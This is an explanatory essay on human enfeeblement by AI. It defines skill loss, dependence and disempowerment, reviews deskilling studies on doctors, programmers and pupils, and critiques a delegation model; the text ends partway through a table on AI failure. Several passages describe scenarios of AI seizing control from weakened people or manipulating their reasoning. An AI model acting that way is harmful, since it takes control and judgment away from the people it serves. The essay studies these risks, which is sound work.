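# When Human Enfeeblement by AI Would Be Catastrophic

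## What is enfeeblement, and when is a loss catastrophic?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), human enfeeblement means the loss of human ability that comes from handing work and decisions to machines. An accountant who lets software do every reconciliation may forget how to do one by hand, and a trainee who starts out with that software may never learn. Researchers who study the gravest risks from AI have counted enfeeblement among them since about 2019, alongside AI-designed weapons and systems that escape human control. Enfeeblement is less obviously catastrophic than those other risks, because people have handed tasks to machines for centuries and forgotten how to do many of them, mostly without harm. Whether it could be catastrophic depends on what people lose and whether they could get it back.

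### Three losses that come apart

Much of the confusion about the word "enfeeblement" comes from treating three different losses as one. Skill loss means people can no longer do something unaided that they once could, or never learn to do it. Dependence means a function people need would stop or become much worse if the AI performing it became unavailable. Disempowerment means people lose influence over decisions and institutions, whether or not they keep their skills.

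Horse riding is an example of skill loss alone. Two centuries ago, riding was common in many countries. Few people there can ride now, and nothing depends on it. Those countries do depend on engines, but not because people forgot how to ride. A nation of excellent riders would be nearly as badly off without lorries, because horses could not haul enough food for a modern city. Keeping an old skill alive does not by itself end dependence on the technology that replaced it.

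People can depend on AI without losing a skill, as they do with email. Mail providers use machine-learned filters to remove junk before anyone sees it. Nearly everybody can still tell a junk message from a real one, but email would become much worse within a day if the filters stopped, because people don't have time to do the sorting themselves. People can also be disempowered without losing skills or becoming dependent. Under a dictatorship, a country's engineers, doctors and farmers may be as capable as any in the world and keep everything running, but have no say in how the country is governed.

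Stagnation is different from all three: a stagnant civilisation stops making progress but keeps the abilities it already has.

### How the term came into use

The current use of the word "enfeeblement" comes mostly from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) is mainly about building machines that pursue what people want, and it discusses enfeeblement as a problem that would remain after that project succeeded. Russell argues that knowledge in books has no effect until somebody learns it, so each generation has to learn what the last one knew. He puts the total effort so far at about a trillion person-years, or ten years for each of the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived. People made that effort because civilisation would have collapsed without it. Once machines can both hold the knowledge and apply it, the practical reason to learn disappears,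 and Russell thinks the culture of rewarding competence, from school grades to Nobel prizes, might decay quickly afterwards. The decay would be hard to reverse, because a generation that had not learned the knowledge could not teach it. One of Russell's illustrations is E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), whose characters depend on a machine for all their needs and fill their days with lectures.

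The claim about motives is the weakest part of this argument, because many people learn things that are of no use to them. Russell answers that this curiosity developed in cultures that needed learning, so nobody can count on it to outlast the need.

The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorts risks into two tiers. Tier 1 covers the deployment of AI systems that are misaligned with human survival and too powerful for humanity to stop. Tier 2 covers social conditions that make such deployments more likely. One of these conditions, "Type 2c", is human enfeeblement, in which AI systems make people physically or mentally weaker, whether through "assistance or interference".

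This definition is broader than Russell's worry in two ways. It includes physical decline, since people might grow frail if machines did all their labour. It also includes harm from interference as well as from help, so an app that ruined its users' attention would qualify even if they had delegated nothing to it. The definition does not include loss of influence over decisions. Critch and Krueger have a separate entry, Type 2b, for economies in which autonomous companies trade among themselves and most people lose the power to bid for the survival of their own species. This could happen even if people's abilities had not declined.

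To guard against enfeeblement, they propose that societies agree on metrics for attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills, and keep tracking physical health, so that people would notice a widespread decline. These metrics would detect a population getting weaker or less sharp, but probably not the loss of skills that only a few specialists have. For example, literacy scores could rise in a country where nobody can still restart the power grid by hand.

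*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) puts this know-how at the centre of its account of enfeeblement, one of the eight speculative hazards it lists. In the main text, know-how erodes as people delegate more and more important functions to machines, and humanity then "loses the ability to self-govern and becomes completely dependent on machines". The paper thus puts skill loss, disempowerment and dependence in a single sentence, where the first apparently causes the other two. It compares the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines tend to every need of idle passengers on a spaceship.

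Their appendix puts the events in a different order. AI does more and more kinds of work faster and more cheaply than people, and organisations voluntarily cede control to it in order to keep up. People become economically irrelevant and find it hard to re-enter the industries that AI has automated. After that, they have few incentives to gain knowledge or skills. Because people lose control before they lose competence in this version, better training would do little for those whose employers have already stopped asking them to decide anything.

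If persuasive or manipulative AI made people reason badly, Hendrycks and Mazeika would classify that as a separate hazard, "eroded epistemics". Critch and Krueger seem to include it in enfeeblement, because they use the word "interference".

By 2024 the term had entered the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere gathered from 43 earlier classifications. Its domain for human-computer interaction has two parts, one on overreliance and unsafe use and the other on the loss of human agency and autonomy. The part on agency lists becoming "cognitively enfeebled" as one possible result of delegating key decisions to AI, along with feeling disempowered and losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life. The term no longer covers physical weakness here, and the repository lists overreliance on AI separately.

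Two people who disagree about whether enfeeblement would be a catastrophe may therefore be picturing different things, such as falling test scores and the end of self-government. All four accounts involve lost ability, so the most useful definition of enfeeblement is broad skill loss across a society, caused by delegation to AI and usually accompanied by dependence. This definition leaves out disempowerment so that it remains an open question whether people who lose their skills must also lose power. Hendrycks and Mazeika's wording tends to close that question.

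### When a loss is an existential catastrophe

Most writers who call enfeeblement "catastrophic" have a technical notion in mind, that of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls the two definitions essentially equivalent, because extinction would also destroy that potential and Ord uses "humanity" to cover roughly what Bostrom means by intelligent life that began on Earth. In plain terms, an existential catastrophe is human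 extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been.

Bostrom distinguished four classes of outcome by how they relate to technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that anyone could achieve. Humanity could die out before reaching maturity, or survive but never reach it ("permanent stagnation"). It could reach maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed form ("flawed realisation"), or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards ("subsequent ruination"). Permanent stagnation also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, in which people lose many abilities. A world in which superb machines look after people who can do nothing for themselves would more naturally count as a flawed realisation, if it counts at all.

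Critch and Krueger leave these wider classes (permanent stagnation and flawed realisation) out of their existential risk agenda, partly to avoid a debate about which futures are suboptimal. They call enfeeblement a serious risk to the value of human society as it now exists, but they include it in their scheme because it could raise the chance of extinction.

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by their lasting outcome: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation is intact but in a terrible form with little or no value. *What is lock-in*, an essay from Formation Research, quotes Ord's description of three kinds of dystopia. In an undesired dystopia, people do not want their world but can hardly coordinate to change it. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, illustrates this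 with a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander. Two rules require everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and to join in killing anyone who breaks either rule, so the system survives although every citizen hates it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its wishes on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have, though it falls far short of what they could have achieved.

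Each of these outcomes has a version that begins with enfeeblement.

| Outcome in Ord's scheme | A route to it from enfeeblement |
| --- | --- |
| Extinction | An AI seizes control from people too weak to stop it, and they die out |
| Unrecoverable collapse | AI fails across many systems, and nobody can restart what it ran or rebuild later |
| Undesired dystopia | Rival organisations keep ceding decisions to AI, and people who dislike the result no longer know how to undo it |
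| Enforced dystopia | Rulers with AI no longer need the cooperation of a population that cannot resist them |
| Desired dystopia | Contented people in the care of machines stop learning and do not miss it |

The desired dystopia is the contentious one because people with different values can disagree about whether it is a dystopia. According to the EA Forum entry, a classical utilitarian could call it a dystopia if everyone forever enjoyed the life of today's most privileged people, because far more happiness was attainable. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering could see nothing terrible in the lives of the contented people in the table's last row.

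### Disaster and permanent loss

All these definitions depend on permanence, and a disaster can be enormous without being permanent. The EA Forum's entry on existential catastrophe counts a collapse of civilisation only if it is both global and irreversible. A global but reversible collapse belongs to the lesser category of global catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the book, Ord gives the Black Death as an example of a disaster that fell short of existential catastrophe. It killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide, but European civilisation did not collapse.

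Enfeeblement might kill nobody and still remove the skills people would need to rebuild after a later disaster. Survivors of the plague, by contrast, kept most of what they knew. This difference is a reason to suspect that the damage from enfeeblement could last, but it is far from proof, because humans originally worked out everything they know without a teacher.

How sure must anyone be that a loss is permanent? Greaves works through this with a case in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of falling. If "potential" meant the best future still possible, this takeover would destroy hardly any potential, because the escape remains possible. That seems the wrong verdict. Greaves therefore prefers to measure the loss in expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.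 An event $C$ is then an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E_X[V])$$

where $E[V]$ is the expected value of the future as things stand, $E_C[V]$ is its expected value supposing that $C$ happens, $E_X[V]$ is its expected value supposing that humanity goes immediately and painlessly extinct, and $\alpha$ is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do for $\alpha$ and that 50% would also be reasonable.

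To apply this to enfeeblement with invented numbers, suppose the future is worth 100 units more than immediate extinction. If a wave of deskilling leaves a 90% chance that people recover fully and a 10% chance that they lose everything, the expected loss is 10 units, which is severe but well below either threshold. If the chance of recovery were only 5%, the expected loss would be 95 units, and the deskilling would count as an existential catastrophe by either standard, even though nothing had yet broken down. Between these cases, the same loss of skill is a risk factor, meaning that it makes a later catastrophe more likely but is not itself one. The classification depends almost entirely on the chance of recovery, which nobody has a good way to estimate for a whole society.

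A loss could be as large in expected value as extinction without being permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tormented people within one century, after which life returns to normal. Greaves suggests adding an explicit condition of permanence for anyone who wants to exclude such cases.

In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. Greaves holds that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, whether or not the public later finds out. Enfeeblement could also become catastrophic before anyone notices. Recovery might become improbable when the last people who could teach a set of skills retire, but there may be no sign of this until the machines fail years later.

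### Four arguments

Writers who regard enfeeblement as catastrophic make four arguments, which differ in the kind of loss they require and the outcome they predict.

- According to the fragility argument, a society that depends on AI would collapse if AI failed widely, because people could not take over in time.
- The lock-in argument is that people who lack competence cannot notice or correct a mistaken course, so it becomes permanent.
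- On the takeover argument, weakened people could not stop an AI, or a group using AI, from seizing control.
- The flourishing argument is that losing the exercise of human capacities is a grave loss even if AI serves people well.

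## How much skill do people lose to AI, and does it come back?

All four arguments assume, to some degree, that people who rely on AI become less able to do things without it. Researchers have begun to measure this in doctors, programmers, pupils and office workers, usually over hours or months. They have to test people without AI, because scores with AI can rise while people's own ability stays flat or falls.

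Recovery also depends on whether people had the skill before they used AI. An experienced radiologist who has got worse at reading scans probably needs only a refresher, while a trainee who relied on AI from the start needs a full education. Fan (2026) distinguishes the "stock" of existing skill from the "formation" of new skill in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Most controlled experiments concern formation.

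### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors track their adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to flag suspicious tissue on the screen. Once the tool arrived, doctors had it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare procedures done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

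According to the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were experienced; each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026).

The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal trend could explain part of the drop, although it remained after they adjusted for several other factors. The doctors also may not have lost any skill. People who expect the AI back tomorrow may look less carefully today, and the researchers suggest that exposure makes clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work unaided. The harm to patients would be the same, but a lapse of attention might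 end soon after the AI was permanently removed.

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing that. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Mori also co-authored the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. In both groups, the rate after removal was statistically indistinguishable from the rate before AI.

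Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because when researchers measured the Polish doctors, they were still using AI on other days. That seems plausible, but the Norwegian trial can't rule out a moderate loss. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. If the two measures of detection are comparable, a fall of between 11% and 24% in the odds would fit both studies. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, too few to show much about them.

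Both studies cover a short period of exposure. Lenharo also mentions accountants who had used automated (non-AI) software for more than a decade and could no longer do several routine tasks after they lost access to it.

### Learners who never acquired it

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because several research teams randomly assigned who could use AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who regularly used the programming language Python but didn't know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They all built two small features with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

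The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, describes this as "17% lower", but 17 is the gap in percentage points. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people would need to notice that an AI had written faulty code.

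Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four participants who handed over the whole task averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. Two others, who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the better engineers may have asked better questions. The quiz came right after the task, and the gap might shrink or grow over a year of work.

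*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the well-known trials, which involved nearly a thousand pupils. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, it took place at one large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with about fifty classes and four ninety-minute maths sessions. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, a second with a version that gave hints but withheld solutions, and a third without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the version that gave hints raised them by 127%. In exams without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI.

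Pupils who had used the guided tutor did about as well in the exams as pupils without AI. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that the large improvement in their practice scores therefore left no measurable gain in what they could do alone. The 17% figure is a gap between groups of pupils. It shows that one group learned less than the other, but not that anyone forgot maths they already knew.

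Other trials that Fan reviews had mixed results. Liu and colleagues (2026), with 1,222 participants, found that AI help harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had studied with unrestricted chatbots scored eleven percentage points lower. In a trial with 211 people, however, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, but participants who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had people practise empathic conversation while an AI criticised their attempts, and the participants improved by almost one standard deviation.

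Some of the more striking gaps may have explanations other than skill loss. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had coded without AI could accurately recall a line of their own program right after the session, compared with 48% of those who had used it. At a later test, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line. But the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks (11.4 minutes versus 5.9), and time spent on a problem helps memory. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for the rest. They had chosen to ask for help, so they may have been weaker solvers from the start.

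### Workers who kept what they learned

Evidence from one workplace suggests that AI can help people gain skill rather than lose it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI tool that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newcomers gained the most. New agents who had the tool from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

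Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything by looking at outages, when the tool stopped making suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. Agents who had used the tool for only a month handled chats little faster during an outage than they had before they got it. Agents who had used it for three months were clearly faster. The benefit was larger among those who had followed the tool's advice more closely, but one would expect the opposite if relying on it had reduced their skill.

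The estimates are noisy, and outages are rare and not necessarily random. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter than the pre-AI baseline during outages but only 10% to 15% shorter when the tool was working. Agents presumably did not get better when they lost the tool, so the chats during outages were probably easier. The outage data also cover how long chats lasted but not whether the agent solved the problem. Still, the data show no sign that the agents got worse, even though most were novices learning on the job, the group that the other trials give most reason to worry about.

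Tsipursky attributes the contrast to the agents staying involved. They followed only about 38% of the suggestions, remained responsible for what they sent, and saw how each customer reacted. A pupil who copies a solution gets none of that practice. Fan also finds, across many studies, that people who do more of the thinking keep or gain more ability. But experimenters have randomised the type of tool, not how much thinking people did with it, so Fan treats the amount of thinking as a strong candidate cause rather than an established one.

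A much larger study provides some support. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for patterns in their practice records that suggest AI help, such as more solutions accepted at the first attempt and fewer quick debugging retries. These patterns predicted smaller skill gains for people who seemed to be substituting AI for practice, but not for people who seemed to be using AI in addition to practice.

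If this explanation is right, how much skill a society loses depends heavily on people's habits. Anthropic classified 574,740 student conversations with its model Claude and found that in about 47% of them, the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. Fan cautions that usage data cover millions of conversations but don't record what people can do without AI, while experiments measure unaided ability in about a thousand people at most. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) came closest to combining the two in a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and their scores fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. This is worrying, but it comes from a single before-and-after comparison on one platform. No study has yet measured the effect on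 a whole society's skills.

### How fast unused skills fade and return

Research on skill decay, most of it unconnected with AI, gives a rough idea of how fast people lose skills when they stop practising altogether. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 measurements from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. People who stopped using a skill lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about thirteen. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) reviewed 53 articles and found that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. Most of what people now hand to AI is cognitive work, so they may lose half of their gain in accuracy at it in less than six months.

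Skill loss varies widely around these averages. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill in managing an emergency airway declines within four to six months, while skill in inserting a dialysis catheter lasts about a year. In one study, trainee surgeons had completely lost the ability to perform a shoulder procedure after six months without practice. Most of this research tested novices soon after a short course. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found little data on fully trained doctors, so nobody knows how well twenty years of practice protects a skill.

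Relearning tends to be much faster than learning. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. The students had hardly practised since. The course had cut their time on a test task by about 26 minutes, to a median of 28.5. A year later they needed 34.1 minutes and made more errors, but they had kept roughly three quarters of the gain in speed. When they tried again after a break of about five minutes, they were as fast as they had been at the end of the course, though their quality scores recovered only in part. The students had no warm-up before the first attempt, so a few minutes of stitching might have removed part of the apparent loss. Schildt and colleagues also warn that harder skills might not return so easily.

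Airline pilots are a useful case because they have worked with automation for whole careers. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites research on pilots who fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight. In simulators, 38% to 44% of them failed basic tests of situational awareness, roughly the ability to keep track of what the aircraft is doing. According to the paper, the pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand but had become worse at the thinking part of the job. This would fit the finding that cognitive skills fade faster. However, one of the two papers cited for this, by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), is subtitled "flight deck automation erodes fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots", which is nearly the opposite. It is safer to conclude that pilots lose some skills and that researchers disagree about which ones.

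The US Federal Aviation Administration responded with safety alerts, the first in 2013, recommending that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet stretches of cruise. Pilots can follow this advice because they originally learned to fly by hand, and instructors and simulators are available if they need a refresher. People who learned a job with AI from the start would have no old skill to revive. They would need to find someone who could still teach them to do the job without AI, which is the problem Russell raised about whole generations.

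### A model in which skill collapses

Park, Kim and Han, electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, have tried to predict where this process ends. Their model has two quantities that change over time, both between 0 and 1: people's capability $H$ and the share of tasks they delegate to AI, $D$. The first equation describes learning and forgetting:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H + \varepsilon)(1 - H)(1 - D) - \beta H D$$

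The first term is learning, at a rate set by $\alpha$. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves $(1-D)$. They learn faster the more they already know $(H+\varepsilon)$, but slow down as they near mastery $(1-H)$. The small floor $\varepsilon = 0.01$ lets them start learning again from zero skill. The second term is forgetting, at a rate set by $\beta$, and it grows with the skill people still have and the share of work they delegate.

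The second equation describes how delegation spreads:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1 - D)\left[\gamma (K - H) + \delta \bar{D}\right]$$

$K$ is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as $H$. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and $\gamma$ sets how fast. The second term in the brackets is social pressure, which has strength $\delta$ and rises with the average level of delegation $\bar{D}$. The factor $D(1-D)$ keeps delegation between 0 and 1 and makes it change slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

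The equations form a loop in which delegation erodes skill, which widens the gap between AI and people and leads to more delegation. When $K$ is below 1, there are two stable outcomes. Either people keep full skill and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and have no skill left. A society's starting point determines which one it reaches.

To find a threshold, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps with some random variation, starting at a capability of about 0.8. With $K$ below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.8. It ended at 0.594 with $K$ at 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90, and 0.045 at 0.95. The fall was steepest near 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. Varying the other settings moved this threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92. They call the effect the "enrichment paradox", after a result in ecology where a richer food supply destabilises the animal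 populations that live on it.

The threshold is less solid than those figures suggest. In the equations, the skilled outcome remains stable up to $K=1$, and nothing special happens at 0.85. The early collapse appears in the simulation because random variation pushes people over the dividing line between the two outcomes, as Park and colleagues explain. The simulations also include "scope", the share of mental tasks that AI can do, which appears in neither printed equation. Scope is important to the argument because Park and colleagues use it to explain why calculators did no comparable damage. A calculator is nearly perfect but covers about 1% of the mental tasks of daily life.

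Two of their results concern policy. First, AI that fails from time to time leaves people more capable, because each failure forces them to practise. With $K$ at 0.9, capability ends at 0.127 if the AI is perfectly reliable and at 0.346, 2.7 times as high, if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. Second, if a rule makes people do a fixed 20% of tasks without AI, about one working day a week, capability ends at 0.305, compared with 0.159 without the rule.

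Taken literally, the model implies that one AI-free day a week slows the decline but leaves a society at 0.305 of full capability, barely above the 0.3 that Park and colleagues label collapse. They report that second result as preserving 92% more capability, and they write in their introduction that such a rule would preserve most of human capability, but by their own figures more than two thirds is lost. To pass 0.5, which they treat as the line for resilience, people would have to work without AI two days in five.

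They test the objection that people who hand over one skill can put the time they save into another. In a version of the model with two skills, this works slightly while AI is good at only one of them, but both skills collapse when AI becomes good at both.

### How well the model fits the evidence

Park and colleagues derive their forgetting rates from the kinds of study described above. They convert a 21% relative fall in detection among Polish doctors over twelve weeks into a rate of 0.02 per week, and a 17% gap among Turkish pupils over four sessions into 0.047 per session. Any single before-and-after comparison yields some rate, so these fits could not have failed, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They also treat the pupils as having forgotten maths, but the trial showed that the pupils had learned less of it than their classmates, so the gap belongs in the model's learning term. For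 the pilots, they convert a 38% failure rate on a test into a 38% loss of average capability, which requires a strong assumption about what failing means.

A more serious test uses maths scores from PISA, the international survey of fifteen-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The first equation fits well, accounting for about 95% of the variation in 102 country averages with only three fitted numbers. But internet use is not the same as delegating work to AI, chatbots were not widely used until the very end of the period, and much else was changing in the countries whose scores fell. More importantly for the threshold, the test covered only the first equation, and the loop between falling skill and rising delegation also needs the second. Park and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence for the second equation: programmers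 came to accept 34% of an AI assistant's suggestions, up from 30% six months earlier, with less experienced programmers accepting more; pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 handed over nearly all their problem-solving; and 42% of non-expert physicians accepted wrong diagnoses from an AI. These findings suggest that people rely on AI they think is capable, but none of them shows people delegating more because their own skill has fallen.

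### Would the loss be irreversible?

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. This is the claim that matters most for existential catastrophe, where everything turns on permanence, and it is possible to check it against their own equation. Suppose that people have lost all capability and the AI then disappears. Delegation is zero, forgetting stops, and what remains is

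$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H + \varepsilon)(1 - H)$$

Solving this for the time $T$ that people need to climb from zero to half of full capability gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon} \approx \frac{4.6}{\alpha} \quad \text{for } \varepsilon = 0.01$$

So the answer depends almost entirely on the learning rate, and the paper uses three different ones.

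| Learning rate $\alpha$ | Where the paper uses it | Time from zero to half capability, if the rate is per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.013 | Fitted to school scores | About 350 years |
| 0.05 | Simulations | About 92 years |
| 1.0 | Estimating the forgetting rates | Under 5 years |

The paper gives two other recovery times for the middle rate. One is 77.8 time units, almost exactly what the equation yields if people start from a capability of 0.01 instead of zero. The other, about 2,000, looks like a mistake. It matches the time full recovery would take if people kept learning at their initial pace of 0.0005 per step, but in the equation they speed up as they learn, because knowing something makes it easier to learn more.

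The rate fitted to school scores, 0.013 per year, is too slow to describe how people learn. Children start with almost no maths, and at that rate a child would need about three and a half centuries to become half competent, whereas real children take roughly a decade. The fitted rate probably reflects how slowly national averages change between surveys. For a country that still had teachers, textbooks and a pressing reason to learn, a rate closer to the one in the bottom row of the table seems more likely.

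The main reason to take the longer recovery times seriously is that there would be no teachers after a complete loss, but the model handles this poorly. The lack of teachers would most naturally be represented by a lower floor $\varepsilon$, which stands for whatever training and documentation survive. Cutting that floor to a tenth of its value lengthens the recovery by only about half, from 4.6 to 6.9 divided by $\alpha$. Losing every teacher would presumably lower the learning rate itself, which Park and colleagues keep fixed. History is a better guide than this equation to how long people would take to rebuild a skill that nobody living has.

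In the model, the loss lasts as long as good AI remains available. People with no skill have no reason to take work back, so they keep choosing to delegate everything and their capability stays at zero. They recover if the AI goes away, but they may not survive until then, because even five years, a short time to rebuild a profession, is far too long to wait for electricity.

### A threshold that AI has already passed

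Park and colleagues estimate $K$ by dividing an AI model's test score by that of human experts. They average this ratio over a broad academic exam, a set of programming problems, the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam. Their estimate is 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), which is just above the threshold, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 (April 2025). On two of the four tests, GPT-4.1 reaches the cap of 1, where the equations no longer have a stable outcome in which people keep their skills.

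If both the threshold and this table are right, human skill in medicine, law and programming has been heading for collapse since 2023 or soon after. The evidence on doctors and programmers shows no sign of this so far, but that doesn't count against the model, which is loose enough to fit almost any observation. It doesn't specify how long a time step lasts, and forgetting rates differ widely between fields. Someone who delegated everything from March 2023 to December 2026 would have lost about 98% of their skill at the rate fitted to the Polish doctors, and about 9% at the rate fitted to pilots.

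Exam scores may also overstate what AI can do in a real job. Park and colleagues agree that their values of $K$ are upper bounds, and they note that a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would give a value of 0.83, slightly under the threshold. This would delay the crossing only briefly, because AI has kept improving and a later model would cross the threshold instead.

The second equation assumes that people delegate whenever AI is better than they are, which is probably the assumption most open to doubt. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, yet people still study and play chess because they enjoy it and because tournaments forbid computer help. Yao's data on competitive programmers suggest that contests that prohibit AI select for people who have acquired the skill. Professions can similarly give candidates a reason to practise by requiring them to pass an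 exam or earn a licence unaided. Such rules limit delegation however good AI becomes, but only while institutions enforce them.

Park and colleagues concede that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the existence of a threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis". They name two results that would support it: a sudden drop in skill as AI improves past some level, and a recovery after AI's removal that is much slower than the decline. The Norwegian trial had the right design to detect a slow recovery, with measurements before, during and after AI use, but its doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout and their skill did not collapse. A proper test would need people who had stopped doing the work entirely and then had to start again.

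## Could dependence turn an AI failure into a collapse?

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people suddenly need to do work that none of them has ever done, and they die because they can't do it. They live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, light, music and conversation. Technicians still tend the Machine, but each knows only a small part of it, and Forster writes that "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". The first faults are small: a sigh in the music, mouldy fruit, stinking bathwater. Residents complain to the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest. When the beds stop appearing at night, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Soon the air turns foul, the lights fade and the underground cities fall apart.

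The fragility argument makes a similar prediction about real societies that depend on AI. It has four premises:

1. Functions that people need to survive, such as water treatment, food distribution and medicine, run on AI.
2. The AI fails across many of these functions at once, and the failure lasts longer than people's stocks.
3. People cannot take over the work in time.
4. The society that collapses as a result never recovers.

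The first three premises are enough for a collapse. Calling that collapse an existential catastrophe also requires the fourth, which is by far the hardest to defend.

### When a shortage begins

Whether a failure does serious harm depends on timing. Let $S$ be the number of days people can live on stocks, $R$ the number of days it takes to repair the AI, and $M$ the number of days it takes people to get the function running by hand. A shortage begins only if both $R$ and $M$ are longer than $S$. Its length in days is

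$$\max\big(0,\ \min(R, M) - S\big)$$

because it ends as soon as either the AI or the manual operation is running. The numbers below are invented, but they could describe food distribution in a large city.

| Situation | Stock $S$ | Repair $R$ | Going manual $M$ | Shortage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fault | 10 days | 2 days | 30 days | None |
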